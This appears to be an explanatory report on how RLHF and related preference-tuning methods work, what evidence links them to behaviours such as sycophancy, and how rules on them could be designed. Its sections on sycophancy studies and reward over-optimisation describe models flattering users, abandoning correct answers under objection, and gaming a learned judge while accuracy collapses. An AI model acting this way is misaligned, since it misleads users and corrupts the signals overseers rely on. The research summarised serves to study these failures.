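# How Well the Effects of RLHF Are Understood, and What Evidence Would Justify Regulating Preference Tuning

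## What preference tuning is and what a rule could apply to

Preference tuning is training that changes a language model using judgements about which of its answers are better. The judgements can come from people or from other AI models standing in for them. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict how highly people would rate an answer, then train the language model to score well on that prediction. Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on summarising text. It became famous with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

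A few dozen raters, and the company that instructs them, can shape how a model answers everyone who uses it, which makes RLHF an obvious candidate for regulation. But a rule must specify what it applies to, and "RLHF" covers a sequence of steps that developers now rearrange freely, each with its own people, data and software.

### The pipeline, followed with one prompt

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT, using a recipe that later accounts treat as standard. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the recipe and includes sample prompts such as "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career".

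In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains a network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a vast body of text. The resulting model writes fluently, but its training doesn't mark the career prompt as a request, and it may just add more exercises, as if the prompt came from a worksheet. In a real example from Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B was given the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplied the name, then continued with fragments about gambling law and plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

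Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) closes most of that gap. People write good answers, and the developer trains the model to reproduce them. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. After SFT, the model reliably responds to the career prompt with a list of five ideas. This version is the reference model, the baseline for measuring any later change.

Next, raters compare answers. Suppose the reference model gives two kinds of reply to the career prompt. Answer A lists five practical suggestions, and answer B gives the same five after a sentence of warm reassurance. A rater says which is better. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields six to 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The winning answer may still be incorrect because, as Lambert points out in *Preference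 Data*, it only has to be better than the other answers shown.

The developer then fits a reward model to these choices. It usually starts as a copy of the SFT model with the last layer replaced, so that it puts out a single number r for each answer. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, links those numbers to the raters' choices:

P(B beats A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

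Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If B scores 1 point above A, the formula predicts that a rater will pick B about 73% of the time. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress in their survey of the statistics, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that only the difference matters, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. A legal minimum for "the reward score" would therefore have no fixed meaning. They also note that the basic formula assumes that all raters share a single scale of preference. Where raters disagree about values, fitting one score to everybody can bias the result.

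In the last step the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Chasing the score alone invites over-optimisation, where a higher score goes with worse answers, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The training objective is to maximise

average reward − (1/η) × KL(p ‖ p₀)

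Here p is the tuned model's distribution of answers, p₀ is the reference model's, and the average is over the tuned model's answers. The KL divergence measures how far p is from p₀. It is the average of log(p/p₀) over the tuned model's answers, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. The optimisation pressure is η, and a large η weakens the penalty so that the reward dominates. Lambert reports in *Regularization* that most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty of this kind as of 2026.

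The objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best possible tuned model gives answer y with probability

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(η × r(y)) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Tuning, on this idealised picture, reweights answers that the reference model could already give. Say the reference model gives the reassuring answer B 30% of the time and A 70%, with B still 1 point ahead. At η = 1, B's share rises to 54%; at η = 2, to 76%; at η = 4, to 96%. A preference that raters express about three times in four can therefore become something the model does nearly always, or only somewhat more often than before, depending on a setting that no rater sees. Real training only approximates this solution, and Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some pretraining text to stop the model from losing ground on standard language tests.

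Papers use different symbols for the KL coefficient, which is 1/η here. Many write it as β, including the paper that introduced the DPO method, described below, and Liu and colleagues write it as τ. But *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses β for the inverse, η. A reported β of 0.1 therefore means η = 10 in the DPO paper's notation and η = 0.1 in Shapira and colleagues' notation.

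### Other routes to the same behaviour

In best-of-n, the developer draws n answers from an unchanged language model, scores each with the reward model, and shows the user only the top one. Shapira and colleagues treat n as another way to adjust optimisation pressure, and the career example supports this. With n = 4, the user sees A only if all four draws are A, so B appears 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% of the time, the same share as training at η = 2. Researchers often estimate the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference model with the formula log(n) − (n − 1)/n, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true value can be quite different. In the career example, the formula gives 0.64 and the true value is 0.45. Best-of-n is not strictly preference tuning, since it trains only the reward model, but users see the same change in behaviour.

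Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the exact solution above and solved it for the reward, which equals (1/η) × log(p/p₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so the raters' choices can be modelled using only the language model's probabilities. The developer can then fit the language model directly to the comparisons, without reinforcement learning. With the figures for η = 2, the formula gives B the same 1-point lead over A that the reward model did. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat RLHF on summaries and single-turn dialogue. A rule that named RLHF but omitted DPO would treat the two methods differently even though they pursue the same objective using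 the same data.

Feedback can also come from AI models. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic wrote about ten principles, showed a language model pairs of answers to harmful requests, and asked it which answer better fitted a given principle. They trained a reward model on these choices and on human choices about helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning as usual. One reason they gave for the method was transparency, since anyone can read ten principles but nobody can read tens of thousands of human labels and state what they add up to. They conceded that automating the judgements might also obscure them.

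### What "RLHF" refers to in 2026

Since 2024, another kind of training, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, has come into use alongside preference tuning. In this method, a program checks each answer, such as whether a sum is right or code passes its tests. No program can check which list of career ideas is better, so Liu and colleagues call the method a complement to RLHF, not a replacement.

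| Method | What judges the answers | Separate reward model | Changes the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People | Yes | Yes |
| DPO | People or an AI model | No | Yes |
| Best-of-n | A reward model | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI model, often with written principles | Usually | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards | A program | No | Yes |

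Developers mix these in different proportions. Some use no preference tuning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every training prompt had a programmatic check, so its developers didn't need a reward model, whose noise they wanted to avoid. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this sort of training, developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), published in April, NVIDIA describes a main stage that used verifiable rewards, then a software engineering stage, and finally RLHF to improve the overall quality of interaction. By October, the overview in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) no longer listed RLHF as a separate stage. For the larger model, NVIDIA trained several specialist "teacher" models and merged their abilities into one student.

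The word "human" in RLHF is also used more loosely now. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents Amazon's open eight-stage recipe, which ends with a stage called RLHF that involved no new human ratings. The team used a public reward model and 75,815 prompts from a public set of human comparisons, but left the people's choices in that set out of the training. They put this stage last to limit the model's exposure to a learned reward, which is easier to game than a test suite. The stage raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark, judged by another AI model, from 38.6% to 53.0%.

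A model may also pick up human preferences in a training stage that isn't labeled as preference tuning. The SFT data for Rufus-Air came from 17 public datasets, several of which contain text written by other companies' finished models. If preference tuning gave those models a habit, SFT on their answers could pass it on. A statute that defined its subject as "reinforcement learning from human feedback" would therefore apply to some models trained with little human feedback and miss others that were influenced by a good deal of it.

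### Where a rule could apply

A method rule restricts how a developer trains a model. An outcome rule restricts what the model does, regardless of how it was trained, and a disclosure rule requires the developer to reveal information. These rules could apply at five points in the pipeline.

A method rule could govern who rates answers and what instructions they receive. The instructions matter at least as much as the people. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. They described the result as a model aligned to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people". Raters who had supplied no training data liked the model's answers about as much as those who had. This is some evidence that the model had not learned only the tastes of its own raters, though the same vendors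 supplied both groups. Rules on raters and data would also have to contend with commercial contracts. Lambert puts a fairly small purchase of preference data at around $500,000, and says that default terms often forbid the buyer to publish the data.

The reward model defines what the language model is trained towards, so *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) treats it as a separate system component that needs independent validation and a new change record at each update. An inspector could check how well it predicts the choices of people who didn't supply its training data. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues measured 69.6% accuracy on such raters, against 72.4% on the raters whose choices were used in training. DPO has no separate reward model, so a rule that covered only reward models would give developers a reason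 to switch to DPO.

**Optimisation.** A developer could easily evade a cap on η, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling η. A cap on KL divergence avoids that problem, but it would still depend on which prompts the developer used to measure the divergence and which earlier version of the model counted as the reference. A pipeline of eight stages has several candidates for the reference model.

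An outcome rule applies to the outputs of the product that people use, whatever method produced them. It therefore covers DPO, best-of-n and borrowed SFT data alike. However, somebody must define the bad behaviour precisely enough to measure it.

**Documentation.** Developers vary widely in how much they disclose about preference tuning. Chang and colleagues name their reward model, prompts and penalty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, in its account of the training process, describes "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" towards the values in the company's published constitution and says that crowd workers contribute "preference selection". That account does not name an algorithm or give the number of raters. Outsiders cannot get these details from open models either. As of 2026, Lambert knew of no open model that had released its full human preference data along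 with the methods used to collect it, and the balance of human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown. Disclosure is therefore the only kind of rule that could be intended to produce evidence the other kinds need.

A full case for regulating preference tuning has to answer four questions, which the career prompt can illustrate.

1. Did the model's behaviour change? A rise in reassuring answers from 30% to 76% would be a clear yes, provided that both figures came from the same prompts.
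2. Did preference tuning cause the change? If the developer also replaced the SFT data between the two measurements, the figures cannot say.
3. Does the change harm people? A kind sentence before five sound suggestions probably does not. The same sentence might, if it persuaded someone to stay in a job that was making them ill.
4. Would the rule reduce the harm at acceptable cost? A ban on RLHF would achieve little if the developer ran DPO on the same comparisons, and it could take away improvements that users value.

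## How to show that preference tuning caused a behaviour

Preference tuning caused a behaviour if the same model, trained identically apart from that stage, would have behaved differently. Nobody can observe the same model with both training histories, so researchers compare the tuned model with the closest substitute they can get. The table ranks five such comparisons from weakest to strongest, by how many other explanations each leaves open.

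| Design | What the researcher compares | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Finished products | Two released models | Any difference in size, pretraining, SFT data, system prompt or preference tuning |
| Stage comparison | One model before and after preference tuning | Any ingredient of that stage, or a chance difference between training runs |
| Varying optimisation pressure | Versions of one model tuned more and less strongly | Any property of the preference data, or chance |
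| Altering the preference data | Versions tuned on different labels or answers | Other traits that changed along with the labels, or chance |
| Repeated randomised runs | Several runs under each condition, assigned at random | Little for the model tested, though other models may respond differently |

### Finished products

Comparing released models takes little work and is often the only option with closed models, but it can mislead readers about the effect of RLHF. Amazon's Rufus-Air started from the same base weights as GLM-4.5-Air, another company's finished model, so comparing the two is cleaner than most such comparisons. On the creative-writing benchmark that Chang and colleagues used to measure the effect of RLHF, RLHF raised Rufus-Air's win rate from 38.6% to 53.0%, while GLM-4.5-Air won 60.3% of the time. Someone who had only the two models' final scores might conclude that RLHF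 had made Rufus-Air's writing worse, when the deficit came from somewhere else in the training recipe.

Comparing two versions of one product has the same weakness if the company changed several things at once, as OpenAI did in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025 because it flattered users.

### A stage comparison with real numbers

A stage comparison requires checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at the end of each training stage, and few developers publish them. Comparing two checkpoints on even a single prompt can be informative. Lambert asked Tülu 3 70B what RLHF is, once after SFT and once after DPO. The SFT version wrote four plain paragraphs, while the DPO version gave similar information at greater length, with numbered lists and bold headings. Kirk and colleagues (2023) used the same design on a larger scale to study the variety of models' answers.

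In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) applied it to sycophancy, which means endorsing or flattering the user when accuracy or sound judgement calls for something else. They tested three openly documented models: Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, and SmolLM3, from Hugging Face. One benchmark they used, SycEval, measures how often a model abandons a correct answer after the user objects. Another, from earlier work by Perez and colleagues, measures how often a model agrees with an opinion the user has just expressed. ELEPHANT measures excessive validation and similar habits in replies to requests for personal advice.

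The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The last two rows, on the quality of chat answers (as rated by an AI judge) and on mathematics, come from the developers' own report, *Olmo 3* (2025).

| Score, % | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval (abandons a correct answer) | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Perez (agrees with the user's opinion) | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
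| ELEPHANT (social sycophancy) | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat quality) | – | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| MATH | – | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |

Subtracting the SFT column from the DPO column isolates the effect of preference tuning. Chat quality rose by 21.5 points and mathematics by 14.5, while the three sycophancy scores rose by only 3.3, 2.2 and 4.0. SFT had already added 31 points on ELEPHANT. Across the three models and three benchmarks, preference tuning raised the sycophancy score in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that pretraining and SFT are mainly responsible.

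The headline figure is that SFT checkpoints already had at least 92% of the preference-tuned model's score. That percentage is measured from zero, but a model that ignored the user's view would score about 50% on the opinion benchmark. Tülu 3 scored 84.8% after SFT and 92.0% after DPO, and the first score is 92% of the second. If only the excess over 50% is counted, SFT accounts for 83% of it.

The choice of test matters more. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) also tested Olmo 3 7B at each stage and found a far larger effect. The model abandoned correct answers 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. The test used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study had first answered correctly, followed by one of 11 objections, none of which proposed another answer. For SycEval, Yang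 and colleagues used maths and medical questions and objections that escalated through four levels, the last of which included citations. The SFT checkpoint already gave way 60.5% of the time, which probably left less room for DPO to increase sycophancy. The same training stage therefore raised sycophancy by 3 points in one test and 20 in the other, with the smaller rise under SycEval's stronger objections. Both teams found that DPO slightly reduced sycophancy in Tülu 3.

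The label on a training stage can also mislead. Olmo 3's largest rise on the opinion benchmark, 11.7 points, came in the final stage, which Yang and colleagues describe as reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. But the developers included general chat prompts in that stage, and for Olmo 3's sibling reasoning model they used a language model to judge the chat answers. If they did the same for this model, some of the rise may be due to what was in effect preference tuning.

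Even a clean difference between two checkpoints does not show which part of the training stage caused it. No human raters compared the answers in most of Olmo 3's DPO data. For about half the pairs, the developers treated an answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, as better than one from a very small model, Qwen3 0.6B. For most of the rest, they used GPT-4.1 as the judge. The table therefore does not directly measure the effect of human raters. The developers also tried different learning rates and amounts of data, then chose a checkpoint partly on informal "vibe tests". Preference tuning also influenced the SFT checkpoint, because its SFT data, like Rufus-Air's, included text from other finished models. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure this influence.

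### Are untuned models already sycophantic?

If a model is sycophantic before any fine-tuning, RLHF cannot be the original source. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) reported such sycophancy. In its test, a user gives a short biography and an opinion, then asks the model which of two answers is right. Agreement with the user rose steeply with model size but hardly depended on the number of RLHF steps, and it was already present at zero steps. Perez and colleagues found this unsurprising because internet text contains many conversations between like-minded people on sites such as Reddit.

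The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2023) doubted the result in *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*. Base models have had only pretraining, and it was hard to see how one would know that a character labelled "Assistant" tends to agree with people. In one test question, the user is a researcher who thinks that work on language generation is going well. On such questions, OpenAI's base models agreed with the user only slightly more than half the time (53.7% for davinci and 53.5% for the newer davinci-002), with no increase at larger sizes. Someone with access to the GPT-4 base model reported 56.7%. Two fine-tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were strongly sycophantic, but OpenAI had trained only the second with reinforcement learning.

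Readers suspected that the prompt format explained the gap. Anthropic's version began the assistant's reply with "I believe the best answer is", whereas nostalgebraist's ended at an opening bracket. Adding the missing words moved davinci to 56.7% and davinci-002 to 52.6%, far too little to close the gap. Nostalgebraist had also averaged the probability of the agreeing answer, while Perez and colleagues had counted how often that answer was the more likely one, but changing the scoring made little difference. Another reader wondered whether Anthropic's "zero steps" model had learned to imitate a polite assistant, but Perez said that it had not. The remaining explanation is that the two companies' base models themselves differed.

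Later base models fall between the two. Yang and colleagues found that three recent ones agreed with the user 71% to 72% of the time, in tests that included politics and philosophy as well as language research. This may be because recent pretraining text contains more chatbot conversations, though nobody in this exchange tested that. Whatever the reason, a developer cannot assume that their own base model has the same baseline as someone else's.

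Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that much of the wider disagreement comes from using "sycophancy" for two behaviours. They tested 13 checkpoints from five model families. In one condition, a wrong claim such as "I think the answer is B" appeared before the question. This shifted every base model towards the named answer, and the shift was larger when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger known to be unreliable. In the other condition, the model answered first and the user then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Most base models kept their answers, while the tuned models abandoned theirs more often, even when they had been confident. In Tülu 3 this tendency was strongest after SFT and weaker after DPO, but in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

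They also separated how far a claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose an untuned model favours the right answer over a wrong one by 1 unit of log-odds, and a tuned model by 4. A claim that pushes both models 2 units towards the wrong answer changes only the first model's answer, although it influenced them equally. In all five families, tuning made models two to twenty times firmer. A model may therefore change fewer answers after tuning because it is firmer, even if it is no less deferential.

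Yao and colleagues tested the effect of the format directly by running base models with the chat markup of their tuned siblings, and tuned models without it. Both behaviours persisted. But the format can still ruin a measurement. The OLMo 2 base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn, so they had to leave it out of the conversational results. Yang and colleagues used reasoned rebuttals, and their base models produced more malformed text than the SFT versions and gave in more often. Yao and colleagues, who used a bare objection, found that base models gave in less often. A researcher has to check that a base model is doing the task before using it as the pre-tuning baseline.

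### Warmth training, an effect of SFT alone

SFT can produce effects that people commonly blame on RLHF. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real chatbot conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer tone, with instructions to preserve the meaning and the facts. They then used SFT to train GPT-4o and four existing open models, with roughly 8 to 70 billion parameters, on the rewrites. This training used no ranked answers and no reward model.

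The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, with error rates rising by an average of 7.43 percentage points. When the user stated a false belief, the gap widened to 11 points. A developer who relied on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics would have missed the change, because the warm models did about as well on them as the originals, apart from one drop in the smallest model.

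Almost any further training can damage a model, so the experiment needed a control. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations, rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold versions' error rates rose by as much as 3 points or fell by as much as 13, while the warm versions consistently made more errors, so tone is the likely cause. The training settings were identical for the open models, but the control is weaker for GPT-4o because the team used a lower learning rate for its cold version than for its warm one.

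The experiment shows that a developer can make an assistant more sycophantic without a new round of preference tuning, but not that SFT would do this to a model that had never been preference-tuned. All five models were finished assistants, and GPT-4o, which wrote the warm replies, had itself been through RLHF. Even so, a rule limited to preference tuning would not apply to a company that trained on a few thousand friendly replies.

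### Changing the amount and the content of preference data

If preference tuning causes a behaviour, more preference tuning should usually produce more of that behaviour. Blank and colleagues trained Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint on random subsets of the model's preference comparisons, and sycophancy rose smoothly with the size of the subset. Matching the released DPO model's sycophancy took at least 75,000 comparisons. This graded increase is hard to attribute to an accident of one released checkpoint. The experiment varied the amount of data rather than the optimisation pressure η, but the amount of data also affects how much training can change the model.

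Training on more comparisons does not always produce a larger effect. Olmo 3's developers found that chat quality and performance on logic puzzles improved up to about 75,000 to 100,000 comparisons and then levelled off or fell, while scores on a mathematics competition were still improving. A study that tests only two amounts could choose one on each side of a peak and find no difference, so testing three or more is safer.

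Varying the amount does not show what in the data is responsible. Blank and colleagues provided the most convincing evidence on that by reversing the labels. They used the portion of Olmo 3's data in which Qwen3 32B wrote every preferred answer and Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. The model trained on the original labels abandoned correct answers 35% of the time, while the model trained on the swapped labels did so 0.6% of the time. The rate for the SFT checkpoint was 12%. The prompts, answers and training method were the same in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference.

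Swapping the labels reverses every difference between the two teachers, not just the difference in sycophancy. To help separate these effects, Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of teachers. The log ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the students' rates (R² = 0.76). But larger teachers also tended to be more sycophantic, so the ratio may partly reflect a gap in general ability.

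SFT on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase. Six other methods that also contrast preferred and rejected answers produced at least as much as DPO, so the contrast between the two teachers seems to matter more than the preferred answers. Reading the data would not have revealed this. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in only 11. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time.

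Blank and colleagues then applied the large-teacher, small-teacher recipe to Tülu 3. DPO on the original preference data had made that model slightly less sycophantic, but DPO on the new data, starting from the same SFT checkpoint, more than doubled its sycophancy. The preference data determined whether sycophancy went up or down, so on this evidence the claim that "DPO causes sycophancy" is too broad to be true or false.

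### The missing open study

The experiments that altered the preference data leave two important gaps. They used answers and labels from AI models, so they don't show what happens when a company changes its instructions to human raters. They also give little idea of how much the result would vary if a team repeated the same training with a different random seed. Blank and colleagues' 15 students can't be used to estimate this variation, because each had a different pair of teachers. Olmo 3's developers averaged their 7B scores over three runs of each test, which reduces noise in the testing of one trained model but doesn't show how much a second model trained the same way would differ.

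An open study could fill both gaps by varying both rater instructions and optimisation pressure. The team would start from a public SFT checkpoint, recruit one pool of raters, and randomly assign half to put helpfulness to the user first and half to put truthfulness first. OpenAI gave the first instruction to the raters who labelled InstructGPT's training data. Both groups would compare the same answers to the same prompts. The team would fit a separate reward model to each group's choices and rescale the two to the same spread, so that a given η means the same for both. It would then train models against each reward model at a low and a high η, giving four conditions.

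Each run should have its own random seed and its own random sample of raters. If all the runs shared one set of comparisons, the study would capture variation from training but not from the choice of raters. A further set of runs with shuffled labels would serve as a control, as the cold models did in the warmth experiment, by showing what training does when the labels carry no information about preferences.

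The formula for the ideal tuned model predicts how the two factors should combine. Suppose the SFT model agrees with a user's false belief 40% of the time. Suppose also that raters told to prioritise helpfulness choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, a reward difference of 0.2, while raters told to prioritise truthfulness are indifferent. Under the helpfulness instructions, agreement should rise to 45% at η = 1 and 60% at η = 4. Under the truthfulness instructions, it should stay at 40%. These numbers are illustrative, but the study must vary both factors because an instruction that looks harmless at low pressure could have a large effect at high pressure.

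The team should preregister the study by publishing its main outcome measures and analysis plan before training any models. One measure could be how often a model endorses a false belief stated in the prompt, and another how often it abandons a correct answer after an objection that gives no reason. The team should also fix the test questions, the wording of the objections and the smallest effect it considers important. Otherwise, a team studying Olmo 3 could report a rise of either 3 points or 20, depending on which test it chose afterwards.

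The study needs enough prompts and enough training runs, and these are separate requirements. For prompts, a standard formula gives the number per arm needed to distinguish two rates, p₁ and p₂:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that the study would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five, with a 5% risk of reporting an effect when there is none. To detect a rise from 40% to 45%, the study needs about 1,530 prompts per arm. Smaller effects require many more. For the rise from 60.5% to 63.8% that Yang and colleagues found on SycEval, the formula gives about 3,400 per arm, and they drew 1,000 questions for that benchmark. The formula assumes different prompts in each arm, so a team that uses the same prompts in every arm can often manage with fewer.

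More prompts can only show that two particular trained models differ. To attribute the difference to the instructions, the team must know how much models differ when the instructions are the same. Suppose, again for illustration, that repeated runs have a standard deviation of 3 points. Two single runs with identical instructions would then differ by 5 points or more about a quarter of the time. The number of runs per arm needed to detect a 5-point effect is

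n = 2 × 7.85 × 3² / 5² ≈ 5.7

or about 6. The usual correction for small samples makes it 7. If the standard deviation were 6 points, the formula would give 23, so a pilot study should estimate the spread first.

Crossing the two factors means every run helps measure the effects of both. With three runs in each of the four conditions, 12 in total, there are six runs for each set of instructions and six for each level of pressure. Those 12 runs could also detect a difference of about 10 points between the effect of the instructions at high pressure and their effect at low pressure, which is smaller than the 15-point difference in the example above. Detecting the 5-point effect at low pressure on its own would take about six runs per condition, or 24 in total.

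Each result would favour a different kind of rule, at least for models like the one tested. If sycophancy rose only under the helpfulness instructions, regulators would have some reason to look at what companies tell their raters. If it rose with optimisation pressure under both sets of instructions, changing the instructions would not be enough, and limits on optimisation would deserve more attention. If neither the instructions nor the optimisation pressure changed it by more than a few points, regulators would do better to target SFT data or the finished model's behaviour.

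## What happens when a model is optimised against an imperfect reward

A reward model can predict most of its raters' choices and still be a poor training target. Developers usually check its accuracy on answers like those in its training data, but tuning favours the answers that score highest, and an unusually high score is often partly due to the reward model's error. Stronger optimisation therefore gives these errors more influence over the finished model.

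Random error alone makes high scores overstate quality. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be only 1 point better than average. But higher-scoring answers are still better on average, so this noise cannot explain why quality eventually falls. For quality to fall, the errors must grow as answers become less like the training data. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra text stops helping.

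### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect at OpenAI. Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. Its scores counted as true quality, and its choices supplied the training data for smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model and recorded the true reward. Two curves fitted the results:

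best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in true reward over the reference model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from it. The constant α sets how quickly quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors pull it down. (This β is not the KL coefficient.)

For illustration, let α = 1 and β = 0.2 in best-of-n. The gain peaks where the slope of the curve, α − 2βd, reaches zero. This happens at d = α/2β = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 draws per prompt by the usual formula. The gain at the peak is α²/4β = 1.25. Four draws give 0.67 and 16 give 0.99, while 60,000, which is past the peak, give 1.16. In reinforcement learning, the gain peaks where log d = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.5, a KL divergence of 20, and the gain is 1.8.

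Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held up to n = 60,000. But the curve describes averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the small reward model scored "A sponge" highest out of 10 answers. Out of 100, the highest-scoring answer was about a tornado, which the stand-in for human judgement rated far lower. Out of 30,000, it was about a pothole, and the stand-in rated that above the sponge, so even the experiment's standard of "true" quality was fallible.

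Suppose the law capped KL divergence, and two developers' curves differed only in β, which was 0.4 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Reinforcement learning would peak at a KL divergence of 20 for the first and 7.4 for the second. A cap of 20 would suit the first, but the second could lose about 18% of its achievable gain by training up to it. If both trained up to a cap of 10, the first would lose about 5% and the second about 1%, so the limit need not be exact. But Gao and colleagues found that β fell as reward models grew, so a regulator would still need some idea of how good each developer's reward model was. The cap would also have to differ by method, since reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

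DPO follows a similar curve. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tuned models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven KL settings. GPT-4 compared the results with summaries written by people, and win rates rose and then fell under all three methods. The formula for the reinforcement learning curve fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d did about as well, so the logarithmic term is less certain than the rise and fall. Some models did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. Neither the training loss nor accuracy on preference pairs reliably tracked the win rate, so a developer using DPO would have to judge the model's answers to notice the decline.

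Larger models over-optimised less in these DPO experiments. Gao and colleagues had found that the size of the language model made almost no difference to over-optimisation, while a larger reward model reduced it. The results are compatible because in DPO the language model also serves as the reward model.

More preference data raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model the achievable gain grows at most with

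√min(K, log M)

where K is the limit on KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. If M is the bottleneck, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 adds only about 12%. It also follows that developers should loosen the KL limit only in step with log M. To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model as the rater and trained reward models of up to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gains for the smallest reward model, but log M itself explained 99.0%. The experiment therefore supports slow growth more firmly than it supports the exact formula. It involved no human raters, and Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a language model.

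A fall in quality can also appear on tasks where answers can be checked without relying on a judge's opinion. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained small models on school mathematics problems, with another language model scoring the answers. The judge was given the correct solution to each problem. Without any safeguard, its scores rose while the share of correct answers collapsed. The accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 37.5% to 1.9%.

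OpenAI, a Stanford-led group and a Tokyo-led group have all found over-optimisation, using different training methods and standards of quality, so it is one of the better-established effects of optimising against a learned reward. The point at which quality peaks is much less certain for current commercial models, because the language models tuned in these three studies had no more than 7 billion parameters.

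### Length and formatting

Length is the most familiar feature that reward models overvalue. RLHF tends to lengthen answers, and Lambert's explanation in *Beyond "Just Style"* is that people who compare answers quickly may take a longer one to be more thorough. Tülu 3's answer to the question of what RLHF is grew from about 290 words after SFT to about 530 after DPO, even though the developers had used a version of DPO that corrects for length. The problem became so common that two popular benchmarks, AlpacaEval and WildBench, now adjust their scores for length.

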